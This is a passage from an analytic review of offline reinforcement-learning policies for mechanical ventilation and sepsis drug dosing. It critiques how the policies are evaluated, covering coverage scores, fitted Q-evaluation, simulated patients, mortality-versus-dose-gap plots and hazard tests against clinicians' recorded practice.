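- HybridIQL uses implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for recorded actions and then trains the policy to imitate the better ones. In the team's code, each recorded action gets a weight of exp(100A), up to a maximum of 100, where A is its estimated advantage over a benchmark for that state. An advantage of 0.046 is enough to reach the maximum, and a disadvantage of 0.046 cuts the weight to 0.01. The policy in effect copies the decisions that beat the benchmark and ignores the rest.
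- HybridEDAC trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. The networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions, so the lowest estimate is usually pessimistic. But the policy can still choose an action that no clinician took if all the networks overrate it.
- FactoredCQL uses conservative Q-learning, like DeepVent, and chooses among bins. To save computation, it values a combination by adding up separate values for each setting. It can't learn that, for the same patient, a high PEEP helps only if FiO2 is also high.

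"Hybrid" means that the first two learners handle numerical settings directly, without bins, alongside the choice of ventilation mode.

### Value and coverage rank the policies in opposite order

The team estimated each policy's value with a version of fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | Not given |
| HybridIQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
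| FactoredCQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

All three policies have higher estimates than the clinicians, but coverage worsens as the estimates rise. HybridEDAC's estimated improvement over the clinicians is three times HybridIQL's (5.81 against 1.93). Some of the extra improvement may be real, but HybridEDAC's estimate is the least trustworthy because FQE extrapolates most for the policy that departs furthest from the records. The team prefers HybridIQL and expects clinicians to accept it more readily, because it differs least from what they already do.

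The team also used coverage to choose which of each learner's checkpoints, the versions of a policy produced during training, to test. For each learner, it took the 10% of checkpoints with the highest coverage and picked the one with the highest estimated value. This prevents a checkpoint from being chosen on an inflated estimate alone, but the cut-off is relative to each learner's own checkpoints. HybridEDAC's chosen checkpoint has a coverage of −38.13, so at least 90% of its checkpoints had coverage no higher than that. A fixed minimum might have rejected all of them.

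The supplement gives separate scores for the five numerical settings:

| Setting | HybridIQL | FactoredCQL | HybridEDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | −11.77 | −70.74 | −167.77 |
| Respiratory rate | 4.37 | 0.75 | 2.49 |
| PEEP | 3.00 | −29.89 | −8.76 |
| FiO2 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.74 |
| Driving pressure | 3.74 | −18.04 | −4.99 |

Tidal volume is the setting where the team found the policies' histograms similar to the clinicians'. But if the squared term in the formula dominates, HybridEDAC's score of −167.77 means that its tidal volumes were typically about 18 standard deviations from the network's prediction. For HybridIQL the distance is about 5. Even the most conventional policy seems to depart from recorded practice on tidal volume, though this is not visible in its overall score of −0.38.

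The overall score obscures this because it seems to be an average over the settings. HybridEDAC's five scores average −35, close to its overall −38, but their sum is −175. A true joint log-likelihood would be the sum. When the scores are averaged instead, four ordinary ones partly offset a bad one.

The low tidal-volume scores may also have a harmless cause. The patient variables include the observed tidal volume, which closely tracks the volume clinicians have already set. Clinicians leave settings unchanged for hours, so the network can probably predict the next tidal volume within a narrow margin. Any policy that adjusts tidal volume more often would then get a very poor score, even if each adjustment were small and sensible.

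The team used a distributional version of FQE, which estimates the spread of returns as well as the average, but reported no quantiles. HybridIQL could therefore still do worse than the clinicians for the patients with the worst outcomes.

### Restricting the policy to recorded combinations

For FactoredCQL, the team also limited the available actions in advance. The bins allow 26,880 combinations of the six settings, and the team kept only the 1,870 that occur in the data.

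The reduction was probably less drastic than it sounds. Staff set the tidal volume in volume-controlled ventilation and the driving pressure in pressure-controlled ventilation. The figure of 26,880 fits 2 modes × 7 respiratory rates × 10 tidal volumes × 8 driving pressures × 6 PEEP levels × 4 FiO2 levels, if tidal volume and driving pressure each have one extra bin for "not available". Most of these combinations are contradictory, for example because they fix a tidal volume in pressure-controlled mode. Only 2,688 make sense, 1,512 of them volume-controlled and 1,176 pressure-controlled. On this reading, nine tenths of the original combinations were never real options, and the records contain about 70% of the rest.

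The restriction is also the same for every patient. The team's code allows a combination in every state if it occurs in even one of the more than a million hours of treatment in the data. In the example with two types of patient, clinicians used both 6 and 8 ml/kg, so the restriction would allow the swapped policy.

The restriction can still stop a learner from choosing a combination of settings that nobody has tried. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* likewise concludes that restricting a ventilation policy helps prevent potentially unsafe recommendations. But Papernotes' *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, a summary of the 2026 version, reports that most of that version's gain in coverage came from adding up separate values for each setting, and that the restriction contributed little.

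### Turning bins back into numbers

A policy that chooses a bin, such as a tidal volume of 6–7 ml/kg, must still give the ventilator a single number. The team tested how this conversion affects coverage by sorting HybridIQL's recommendations into bins, turning the bins back into numbers in four ways and scoring the results.

| Number used for each bin | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None (HybridIQL's original numbers) | −0.38 |
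| The most common value (the mode) | −35.99 |
| A random value from a normal distribution around the mode | −262.21 |
| The mean | −618.84 |
| A random value from anywhere in the bin | −2452.91 |

The policy is the same in every row, and only the conversion differs. Even the best conversion lowers its coverage almost to HybridEDAC's level.

The likely reason is that people set ventilators to round numbers. Suppose nearly all the recorded PEEP settings between 4 and 8 cmH2O are exactly 5, with a few at 6 or 7. The mean might be 5.2, a value that staff hardly ever use. A network that has learned a narrow peak at 5 would give 5.2 a very low likelihood, although the difference would hardly matter to the patient. The widest bins are more worrying because the top PEEP bin runs from 20 to 50 cmH2O, so a random draw could result in a recommendation of 45. The average score includes both kinds of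 error but doesn't show how much comes from each.

Low coverage coincided with unreliable value estimates in this test. For every conversion except the mode, FQE either greatly overestimated the policy's value or did not converge. This is the study's best evidence that the coverage score helps show whether to trust an estimated value.

The test also complicates the comparison between the three learners. FactoredCQL's recommendations went through the mode conversion before scoring. Its coverage of −28.53 is better than the −35.99 that HybridIQL gets after the same conversion, so much of FactoredCQL's apparent departure from practice may come from the bins. Comparing HybridIQL with HybridEDAC is fairer because both choose numbers directly, and the one with better coverage still has the lower value.

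### How low is too low?

No score marks the boundary between acceptable and unsafe. Zero is also arbitrary, because recording a setting in different units shifts every policy's score by the same constant. That shift leaves the differences between policies unchanged, but they depend heavily on the spread σ that the network has learned, as the tidal-volume example showed. The 2025 results don't include the clinicians' own score, which would have been an obvious standard of comparison.

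Coverage, like expected return, is a mean, so it can hide rare, extreme values. A score of −38 could come from a policy whose decisions are all somewhat unusual, or from one that makes ordinary decisions 99% of the time and scores about −3,800 on the other 1%. A low quantile of the scores for individual decisions would distinguish the two.

An evaluator could calibrate the score on clinicians' decisions that the network hasn't seen in training. The evaluator would find the score that 95% of these decisions exceed, then report what share of the policy's decisions fall below it. A share near 5% would mean that the policy makes very unusual choices about as often as clinicians do, while a share of 60% would mean that most of its decisions are as unusual as the clinicians' rarest 5%. Eghbali and colleagues apply a calibrated threshold of this kind to individual recommendations and describe the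 result as an interpretable measure of confidence. The effective sample size that Volkers and colleagues used is also easier to interpret, because its unit is patients.

The published version seems to have changed the measure. Papernotes reports that coverage now comes from a model of the clinicians' behaviour, which gives a score of −0.62 for the mode conversion and −1.26 for random values from anywhere in the bin. If the summary is accurate, the mode conversion still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from about 2,400 to 0.64. If that gap is a difference in log-likelihood, random values are typically about half as likely as the mode. The two versions use different bins, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, such a large change suggests that the very large 2025 figures came mostly from the autoencoder and are weak evidence of how far the policies were from clinical practice.

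### Recorded practice as a standard

A policy with good coverage can still be unsafe because, as the IntelliLung team acknowledges, it may recommend unsafe actions that clinicians took in the data. The team's bins for tidal volume go up to 12 ml/kg, well above the safe range of 4–8 ml/kg. A policy that gave 10 ml/kg to exactly the patients who received it in the records would have excellent coverage, but a histogram with the safe range marked would reveal the problem. An evaluator still needs the coverage score as well, because the histogram does not reveal the swapped doses. The team plans to work with clinicians to identify unsafe patterns and to add national and international ventilation guidelines.

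The opposite error is to penalise a good treatment because it is rare. In the older Boston records, the average tidal volume was above the range that research supports, so a policy that followed the research would have worse coverage than one that copied the clinicians. A low coverage score means that the records contain little evidence about a choice. That is a good reason to distrust the choice's estimated value, but it is not evidence that the choice would harm the patient.

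The records are also inexact. *Waveform data capture substantial variation in tidal volume and other respiratory parameters* compared hospital charts with continuous ventilator measurements over 358 patient-days. The charted tidal volumes were wrong by 69 ml on average. For someone with an ideal body weight of 70 kg, this is about 1 ml/kg, the full width of one of IntelliLung's tidal-volume bins. The charted figures record the volumes patients received, which IntelliLung uses to describe the patient's state. A policy that departs slightly from the charts may therefore still match what happened at the bedside.

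Like DeepVent's plots, all of these scores rely on states that patients reached under the clinicians' care, not under the policy's earlier choices.

Tests in hospitals could fill some of these gaps. In 2025 the team expected a study in Germany, Spain and Poland to begin later that year. The IntelliLung poster, *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, describes a "shadow deployment", in which the program runs alongside the existing hospital systems, and a planned review by clinicians of its recommendations on past cases. If staff also noted why they disagreed with a recommendation, the team could begin to separate unusual but reasonable choices from dangerous ones.

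## Ventilator policies tested on simulated patients, 2026

In a simulator, unlike in hospital records, a ventilator policy's own settings determine the patient's next state, so its mistakes can build up. In March 2026 Yu and colleagues, led from the University of Warwick, ran four learned ventilator policies on 98 simulated patients and compared them with clinicians. The team's own method did best. Among the other policies, those with higher estimated returns kept fewer patients within safe limits.

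### From hospital records to simulated patients

The records, from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, cover 11,585 patients and 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation. The team divided the records into two-hour steps and kept 20% of them for testing. At each step, a policy chooses PEEP, FiO2, the respiratory rate, the ratio of breathing-in to breathing-out time, and the pressure of each breath. These settings are divided into bins that allow 13,440 combinations, so the roughly half a million steps include an average of only 37 examples of each combination.

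Two of the learners, DDQN and DeepVent, also appeared in the McGill study. DeepVent here chooses five settings instead of three, so it is presumably a new policy trained with the McGill method. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) chooses only among actions that are reasonably likely under a model of the records.

The team's own learner, T-CQL, adds a Transformer to conservative Q-learning. A Transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and here it reads the patient's recent states instead of only the latest one. T-CQL also varies the penalty on unfamiliar actions with the patient's history S:

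$$\alpha_0\,e^{\beta u(S)}\Big(\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(S,a)/\tau}-Q(S,a_{\text{data}})\Big)$$

The large bracket is roughly the gap between the highest estimated value and the value of the action the clinician took. u(S) is supposed to measure the network's uncertainty, so that the penalty grows for unfamiliar patients. But the team computes u as the variance of one of the network's outputs across the steps of a single history, so it could be high for a patient whose condition swings and low for a stable but very unusual one. Because the bracket is never negative, the network can also reduce its training error just by shrinking u. Unless the code prevents this, T-CQL may end up close to ordinary conservative Q-learning with a memory.

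The simulator is a set of equations for the lungs, the circulation and the exchange of gases between them. Each test ran as a closed loop:

1. Draw a patient's starting conditions, such as lung stiffness, airway resistance and blood gases, from a range calibrated to real patients at Aachen University Hospital.
2. Give the patient's state to the policy, which chooses the five settings.
3. Compute the patient's response, with some random variation, to get the next state.
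4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends, and compare the results with the safety limits.

Yu and colleagues call their 98 simulated patients "digital twins". *Computational tools for personalizing treatment of acute respiratory failure* (Saffaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a review by much of the same group, reserves the full sense of that term for models that continuously exchange data with a living patient. The 98 are not digital twins by that standard.

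### The safe region

A patient had to meet three limits:

- **Oxygen:** the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood (PaO2) is at least 60 mmHg.
- **Carbon dioxide:** the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PaCO2) is at most 60 mmHg.
- **Airway pressure:** the peak pressure is at most 35 cmH2O, to avoid injuring the lungs.

The compliance rate is the proportion of cases that met all three limits. Every published rate equals a whole number of patients out of 98, so each patient seems to have been counted as a single pass or fail. It isn't clear whether passing required safe values throughout the episode or only at the end. This makes a large difference because a patient could spend hours short of oxygen and still finish within the limits.

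A joint rate also makes a policy look worse than the separate rates do. If a policy met each of three limits for 78% of patients, and the three were independent, it would meet all of them for only 47%. The joint rate doesn't show which limits the policy missed or by how much.

The peak-pressure limit differs from the other two because it depends almost entirely on the settings. In pressure-controlled ventilation, the peak is roughly PEEP plus the driving pressure, the extra pressure that pushes each breath in, so a designer could remove every combination that exceeds 35 cmH2O. T-CQL's usual choices on the hospital records, a PEEP of 5–10 cmH2O and a driving pressure of 15–25 cmH2O, stay within the limit. If it chose similar settings for the simulated patients, most of its failures must have come from gas exchange.

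### The two rankings

| Policy | FQE estimate | Compliance | Patients within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47.96% | 47 |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.69% | 34 |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.83% | 41 |
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.88% | 43 |
| DDQN | Excluded | 22.45% | 22 |

Without T-CQL and DDQN, the two orders are exact opposites. FQE puts DeepVent first and the clinicians last, while compliance puts the clinicians first and DeepVent last. With T-CQL back in, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is

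$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{4\times 15}=0.2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies.

The team excluded DDQN for overestimation. If DDQN is included and ranked first by estimated value, the correlation across all five policies falls to −0.4, because DDQN had by far the lowest compliance.

### Why a higher estimate might not mean safer treatment

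None of the three limits appears in the reward. Like DeepVent's original reward, it depends mainly on 90-day survival, with a smaller reward at each step for a falling APACHE II score. It adds another small reward at each step for a falling driving pressure. Oxygenation and blood acidity are only two of about a dozen measurements in APACHE II, so better gas exchange changes the return very little.

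The step rewards also cancel out. Each one is half the improvement since the previous step, divided by the largest value in the data. Without discounting, the driving-pressure rewards over a whole episode therefore add up to

$$\frac{\mathrm{DP}_{\text{first}}-\mathrm{DP}_{\text{last}}}{2\,\mathrm{DP}_{\max}}$$

A policy that doubled the driving pressure for a day and then restored it would lose nothing.

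A policy can therefore improve survival and still have low compliance. Doctors sometimes accept high carbon dioxide on purpose, because gentler breaths protect the lungs. Saffaran and colleagues describe simulations in which a different mode of ventilation cut the mechanical power delivered to the lungs by more than 30%, but moderately raised carbon dioxide. Some of the failures in the Warwick test could reflect this kind of trade-off, though low oxygen would be harder to justify.

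FQE estimated returns for patients like those in the American records, whereas the simulated patients were modelled on people in Aachen with acute respiratory failure. Sharafutdinov, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Simulation of Virtual Patients Reduces Dataset Bias*, list several reasons why intensive-care data differ between hospitals, including admission strategies, treatment guidelines and protocols for device settings. A policy's FQE score could be accurate for one hospital even if the policy would do badly in another.

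Another problem is that the learners' inputs include kidney markers and blood counts, which a simulator of the heart and lungs can't predict. The team presumably held these values constant or filled them in, so a policy that relied on them may have been tested on patients unlike those it was trained on.

Yu and colleagues treat the disagreement as evidence against relying on off-policy evaluation. FQE may well have overrated DeepVent, but this test can't show that it did, because the simulator doesn't model survival at 90 days, the largest part of the return. A more direct check would be to apply FQE to the three limits, using the blood gases and pressures in the hospital records. If the resulting ranking matched the simulator's, the reward would be the likely cause of the reversal. If FQE still ranked DeepVent higher, the cause would more likely be the change of patients or FQE's own errors.

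### Driving pressure

The team also counted how often each policy lowered the driving pressure from its starting value. T-CQL did so for 44.90% of patients, BCQ for 40.82%, the clinicians for 37.76%, DeepVent for 33.67% and DDQN for 20.41%.

T-CQL also did best on driving pressure, but this result largely repeats the compliance rates because the team compared pressures only where gas exchange was adequate. In whole patients, T-CQL lowered the pressure for 44, compared with 47 who met all the limits. The corresponding figures were 40 and 41 for BCQ, 33 and 34 for DeepVent, and 37 and 43 for the clinicians. All three learned policies nearly always lowered the pressure once a patient was within the limits. The team also did not take into account how much the pressure fell.

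### Two hospitals, two reference histograms

On the test records, T-CQL's settings were the closest to the clinicians'. For the simulated patients, the team added the settings used by intensive-care doctors in Aachen to its frequency plots as a second reference. These doctors chose a PEEP of 9–11 cmH2O in 28–29% of two-hour periods and 11–13 cmH2O in about as many. In the MIMIC-III patients that Peine and colleagues studied, the average PEEP was 6 cmH2O.

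So whether a policy looks normal or extreme can depend on which hospital's histogram it is compared with. Yu and colleagues describe the Aachen settings as more aggressive, and T-CQL's slightly higher PEEP as a modest extension of the safe range, but both descriptions are relative to the Boston records.

Some of the difference may come from the patients. *ACTiVE*, a review of a recent ventilator trial on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, lists the presets of a commercial automatic ventilator. PEEP is typically 5 cmH2O for normal lungs and 8–16 for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs. The Aachen settings fall within the ARDS range. Separate histograms for patients with and without ARDS would help to distinguish the effect of a hospital's habits from that of its mix of patients.

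The compliance results don't include the Aachen doctors, who would have been the most natural comparison for patients modelled on their own.

### How strong is the evidence?

T-CQL's lead over the clinicians is four patients out of 98. If the two groups were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about

$$4.1\pm 1.96\times 7.1\ \text{percentage points},$$

or from −10 to +18. The policies presumably faced the same 98 patients, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but it can't rescue the result. At best, T-CQL passed all 43 patients whom the clinicians passed and four more. Four differences in the same direction would still occur by chance one time in eight, on a two-sided test.

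The published margins of error, such as ±1.15 for T-CQL, look much tighter because they describe variation between five runs, not between patients. Some are also hard to explain, such as the ±0.15 for the clinicians. Each patient accounts for about one percentage point, so if even one of the five runs had differed by a single patient, the standard deviation would have been at least 0.4.

The reversal is also uncertain. It depends on gaps of two patients between the clinicians and BCQ and seven between BCQ and DeepVent, and chance alone would reverse the order of three policies one time in six. DDQN's failure is much clearer. It kept 21 fewer patients within the limits than the clinicians did, and the confidence interval for the difference is roughly 9 to 34 percentage points. This failure agrees with the McGill study's frequency plots.

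The comparison with clinicians has another weakness. Doctors in old records can't respond to a simulated patient, so a rule or model derived from their recorded actions must have stood in for them. The 43.88% describes that substitute, whereas a doctor at the bedside might have noticed a falling oxygen level and changed the treatment.

Some evidence supports the simulator. Sharafutdinov and colleagues fitted a simulator from the same Aachen and Warwick groups to 1,007 German patients with suspected ARDS, adjusting unmeasured properties of the lungs until the simulated blood gases matched the recorded ones. The fit was acceptable for 95.9% of patients before the suspected onset of ARDS and for 84.5% afterwards, so the simulator was less accurate once patients became sicker. A good fit to past blood gases doesn't guarantee a correct prediction when a policy chooses settings that the patient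 never received.

The Warwick team built both the simulator and the winning method, T-CQL. Researchers who see a simulator's results while developing a method may unintentionally favour that method by keeping the versions that suit the simulator. Other researchers could check for this by running the same policies in a simulator the team didn't build.

No policy met all the limits for as many as half of the 98 patients, some of whom may have been too ill for any settings to succeed. T-CQL's 47 would be a respectable result if only 60 of the simulated patients could be brought within the limits, but a poor one if all 98 could. The team could find out how many could by trying all 13,440 combinations of settings on every patient, which would take about 1.3 million simulations for a single step. Members of the group evaluated more than 4.8 million changes of settings on models of 98 ARDS patients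 in a separate study, which Saffaran and colleagues describe.

### Other closed-loop tests

Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested *VentAgent* on a different simulator, the open-source Pulse Physiology Engine. They prompted a language model to play several specialist roles and agree on new settings every half hour, and ran it on 100 virtual patients over 24 hours. Unlike the Warwick team, they reported violations separately. In severe ARDS, blood pH fell below 7.15 in 7.98% of cases, compared with 36.57% when the same model was given only a few examples. Removing the role responsible for protecting the lungs improved the oxygenation score in severe cases but cut the lung mechanics score by more than half, which helps explain why it is hard to meet several limits at once. They compared *VentAgent* only with other ways of prompting the model, so the results don't show whether it would outperform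 clinicians or a learner such as T-CQL.

The largest recent test on real patients involved an automatic ventilator that uses physiological formulas, not reinforcement learning. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) covers 1,201 patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The automatic ventilator kept patients in better ranges more often. According to The Bottom Line, the share in the worst, "critical" range was 26.9%, against 45.0% under conventional care, although only 13% of patients had enough data for this comparison. Patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with automation and 16.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and mortality was also similar. Conventional care in the trial followed a strict protocol, so automation might help more in hospitals with fewer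 specialist staff. The gain in compliance was much larger than T-CQL's gain of four patients, but it did not lead to a measurable gain in recovery.

IntelliLung is now being studied in hospitals. BiotechHunter's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit* lists the study as enrolling 530 patients between May 2025 and December 2027. According to Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, the study mainly measures how closely the settings that staff choose match the program's recommendations. Because it is observational, it won't show how patients would fare under the program's own settings. Tundra Space's *AI-Guided Mechanical Ventilation in Children* describes a planned randomized trial that would come closer to showing this by comparing the number of ventilator-free days within 28 days under AI-assisted decisions and standard care. The trial had not begun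 recruiting in July 2026.

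## Sepsis drug doses compared with clinicians' doses

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Researchers can test ventilator policies on simulated patients, but Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that sepsis has no simulator good enough for exploring safety limits. Researchers therefore compare the doses a policy recommends with the doses clinicians gave. Some of these comparisons reveal dangerous recommendations, but one common plot can make a policy that never treats anyone look as good as a learned one.

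### The standard task

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and, if these are not enough, with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality of over 40% in septic shock, the most severe form, and notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed. Because of this dispute, an evaluator can't simply mark a range of correct doses on a histogram.

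Many studies use some version of the task that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) set up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They took 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, the Boston database behind DeepVent, and split each patient's care, up to a maximum of 72 hours, into four-hour windows. The state has 48 variables. For each drug, the policy chooses either no drug or one of the four quartiles of the non-zero doses in the records, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 actions. The reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not. Smaller rewards along the way depend on blood lactate and on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure that is higher for sicker patients.

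Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known system, the AI Clinician, in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system learned from 17,083 patients and sorts every patient into one of 750 groups, each treated as a single state. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the two main results were that the AI Clinician's policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations.

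Estimated value is weak evidence in this task. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports no significant difference between the estimated value of the clinicians' policy and that of giving no treatment. The learned policies are also unstable. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with new random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, compared with the 4% expected from choosing among the 25 actions at random.

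### Doses by severity of illness

Raghu and colleagues drew a 5 × 5 heat map of doses for each of three patient groups, with SOFA scores under 5, from 5 to 15, and over 15. Physicians rarely gave vasopressors except in the sickest group. The learned policy followed this pattern in the two milder groups but not in the sickest one, where it had few records to learn from. Raghu and colleagues conclude that using the policy for these patients might not be reasonable. A single histogram for all patients would have hidden the problem, because very sick patients make up a small part of the data.

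Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were no records of untreated patients this ill, so the algorithm had no evidence that leaving them untreated was a mistake.

Later policies depart from clinicians' doses in different directions. The policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* gives the highest fluid volumes to patients in septic shock more often than clinicians do. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, trained a policy that is very sparing with fluids but uses more vasopressors in the sickest patients. They suggest this offers a new perspective on reducing fluids, but the pattern could equally be an artefact of the data, and the heat maps alone aren't enough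 to tell which.

SOFA is also an imperfect way to sort patients. It adds up scores for six organ systems, so a patient with a failing liver and one with failing circulation can have the same total, although only the second is likely to need vasopressors. The circulation score also depends on the vasopressor dose the patient is already receiving, so clinicians' maps would show heavier vasopressor use at higher scores partly because vasopressor use raises the score.

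### Mortality and the dose gap

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether patients did better when their doctors happened to give the recommended dose. An evaluator can make this plot for one drug as follows:

1. For every window, subtract the dose the clinician gave from the dose the policy recommends.
2. Sort the windows by the size of this gap.
3. For each gap size, work out the share of windows that belong to patients who later died.
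4. Plot mortality against the gap.

For patients with medium SOFA scores, the curve was V-shaped, with the lowest mortality near a gap of zero. Raghu and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy might be valid. The reasoning is that if patients die more often the further their dose is from the recommended one, in either direction, the recommended dose is probably about right.

A drug with no effect at all can produce the same V. Suppose 10% of mild patients and 40% of severe patients die whatever dose they receive:

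| Patients | Number | Clinicians' dose | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 700 | None | 70 |
| Severe | 100 | None | 40 |
| Severe | 100 | Moderate | 40 |
| Severe | 100 | High | 40 |

A policy that recommends a moderate dose for severe patients and nothing for mild ones agrees with the clinicians in 800 cases, and 110 of those patients (14%) die. Mortality is 40% both among patients who received less than recommended and among those who received more. Plotted against the difference between the given and recommended doses, mortality forms a perfect V, but only because the policy and the clinicians agree mostly on mild patients. A policy that never treats anyone also agrees with the clinicians in 800 cases, with 110 deaths, and mortality is again 40% where they disagree.

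Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, found this problem in real data. They drew the plot for a learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random, and a policy that never treats. All three plots had the characteristic shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

Part of the reason is that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other part is how the doses are binned. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every bin except the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the top bin, the gap between its dose and the clinician's is roughly the dose the patient received, so the plot mainly shows that patients on high doses die more often. Gottesman and colleagues advise against the method. The AI Clinician's finding that mortality was lowest where doses matched is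 open to the same objection.

Plotting mild and severe patients separately would remove the V from the example above, because mortality would be flat at 10% in one group and 40% in the other. Real severity groups are much broader. Xu and colleagues still use the plot in *medDreamer*. They write that a good policy should produce a V, and they find one in every severity group except the sickest. But their middle group covers SOFA scores from 6 to 14, and patients at the top of that range are much sicker than those at the bottom and likely to receive higher doses. A curve for a policy that never treats would show how much of the V comes from this difference.

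Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) replaced the plot with a regression in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. Their policy learns its reward from a language model's ratings of hospital discharge summaries. For patient i, $d_i$ is the average distance between the policy's doses and the clinicians', counted in bins and then standardized. For mortality, the regression is

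$$\log\frac{P(\text{death}_i)}{1-P(\text{death}_i)}=\beta_0+\beta_1 d_i+\beta^{\top}X_i$$

where $X_i$ contains age, other illnesses and several measures of how sick the patient was at the start. Counting in bins avoids the problem of very small and very large doses. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.48, so the odds of death were about 1.6 times as high for each standard deviation of distance from the policy. A random policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations.

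However, the random policy is an easy check to pass. Its doses are on average two bins away from both no treatment and the highest dose, so its distance hardly separates mild patients from severe ones. A policy that never treats is a much harder check, because its distance grows with the dose. The regression also doesn't adjust for patients who get worse later, and these patients tend to receive more drugs and die more often.

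Tan and colleagues' strongest results are for days free of organ support, which exclude days on vasopressors. A policy that seldom recommends vasopressors will agree best with the treatment of patients who received few of them, and these patients have more free days by definition. Agreement with the policy can therefore be associated with more free days even if its doses don't help patients. Tan and colleagues describe all their results as associations, not causal effects.

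### Counting rarely recorded doses

An evaluator can also ignore mortality and count how often clinicians chose the recommended dose for similar patients. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) did this in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, using 20,954 patients and 750 states like the AI Clinician's. They calculated the share of recorded decisions in each state that used the recommended action, then averaged the shares over all states. For the 722 states in which clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, they also counted how many times each policy recommended one.

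| Policy | Average share of recorded decisions | Average records per state | Vasopressor recommended (of 722 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' most common choice | 51.4% | 138 | 0 |
| Conventional | 3% | 5 | 562 |
| Constrained, rewarded for survival and common treatments | 24.8% | 61 | 93 |
| Constrained, rewarded only for common treatments | 23.4% | 56 | 134 |

The conventional policy's 3% is below the 4% that choosing at random would average, since the shares of the 25 actions in a state add up to 100%. Like DDQN in the ventilator study, the policy seems to favour actions with too few records for a reliable estimate.

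The constrained policies recommend vasopressors in far fewer of the 722 states than the conventional policy does, but about half of the recommendations are for large doses in both cases.

The constraint limits how far a policy π can move away from the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$ in each state x:

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big|\le\epsilon$$

Here e(x, a) is a bound on the error in what the records show about an action, and it is large for actions with few records. Suppose ε is 0.1, and e is 0.1 for an action with 100 records and 1 for an action with a single record. The policy could then shift 50% of its probability from one action with 100 records to another, because 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, but only 9% from such an action to the one with a single record. The policy must also do at least as well as the clinicians, by its own estimates, on survival and on avoiding rare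 treatments.

Satija and colleagues also subtract 10 points whenever a policy takes an action with fewer than 10 records in the current state. This penalty probably explains most of the difference in the table. Both constrained policies had almost the same results when the team removed the limit ε. A policy with the penalty but no constraints also scored about the same on rare treatments as the constrained policy rewarded for survival. A tight limit does have an effect but leaves little room for improvement. With ε = 0.01 and a reward for survival alone, the estimated survival return was 66, compared with 65 for the clinicians.

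The looser policies' estimates are hard to believe. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a small discount for each window. Since 13.8% of patients died and the clinicians' return was 65, saving every patient over stays of similar length would give a return of about 89. The conventional policy's estimate of 98 exceeds this maximum. The constrained policy that was also rewarded for survival has an estimate of 87, which would require a death rate below 2%. Better doses of two drugs are very unlikely to prevent nine deaths in ten. Counting records is more dependable here because, unlike density-based coverage, it needs no model beyond sorting patients into states.

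### Testing for hazardous choices

Festor and colleagues, who include the AI Clinician's developers, worked with clinical experts to define four situations in which a particular dose would be dangerous. The definitions use mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure, both in mmHg. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

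| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Cases | Clinicians who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Missing fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
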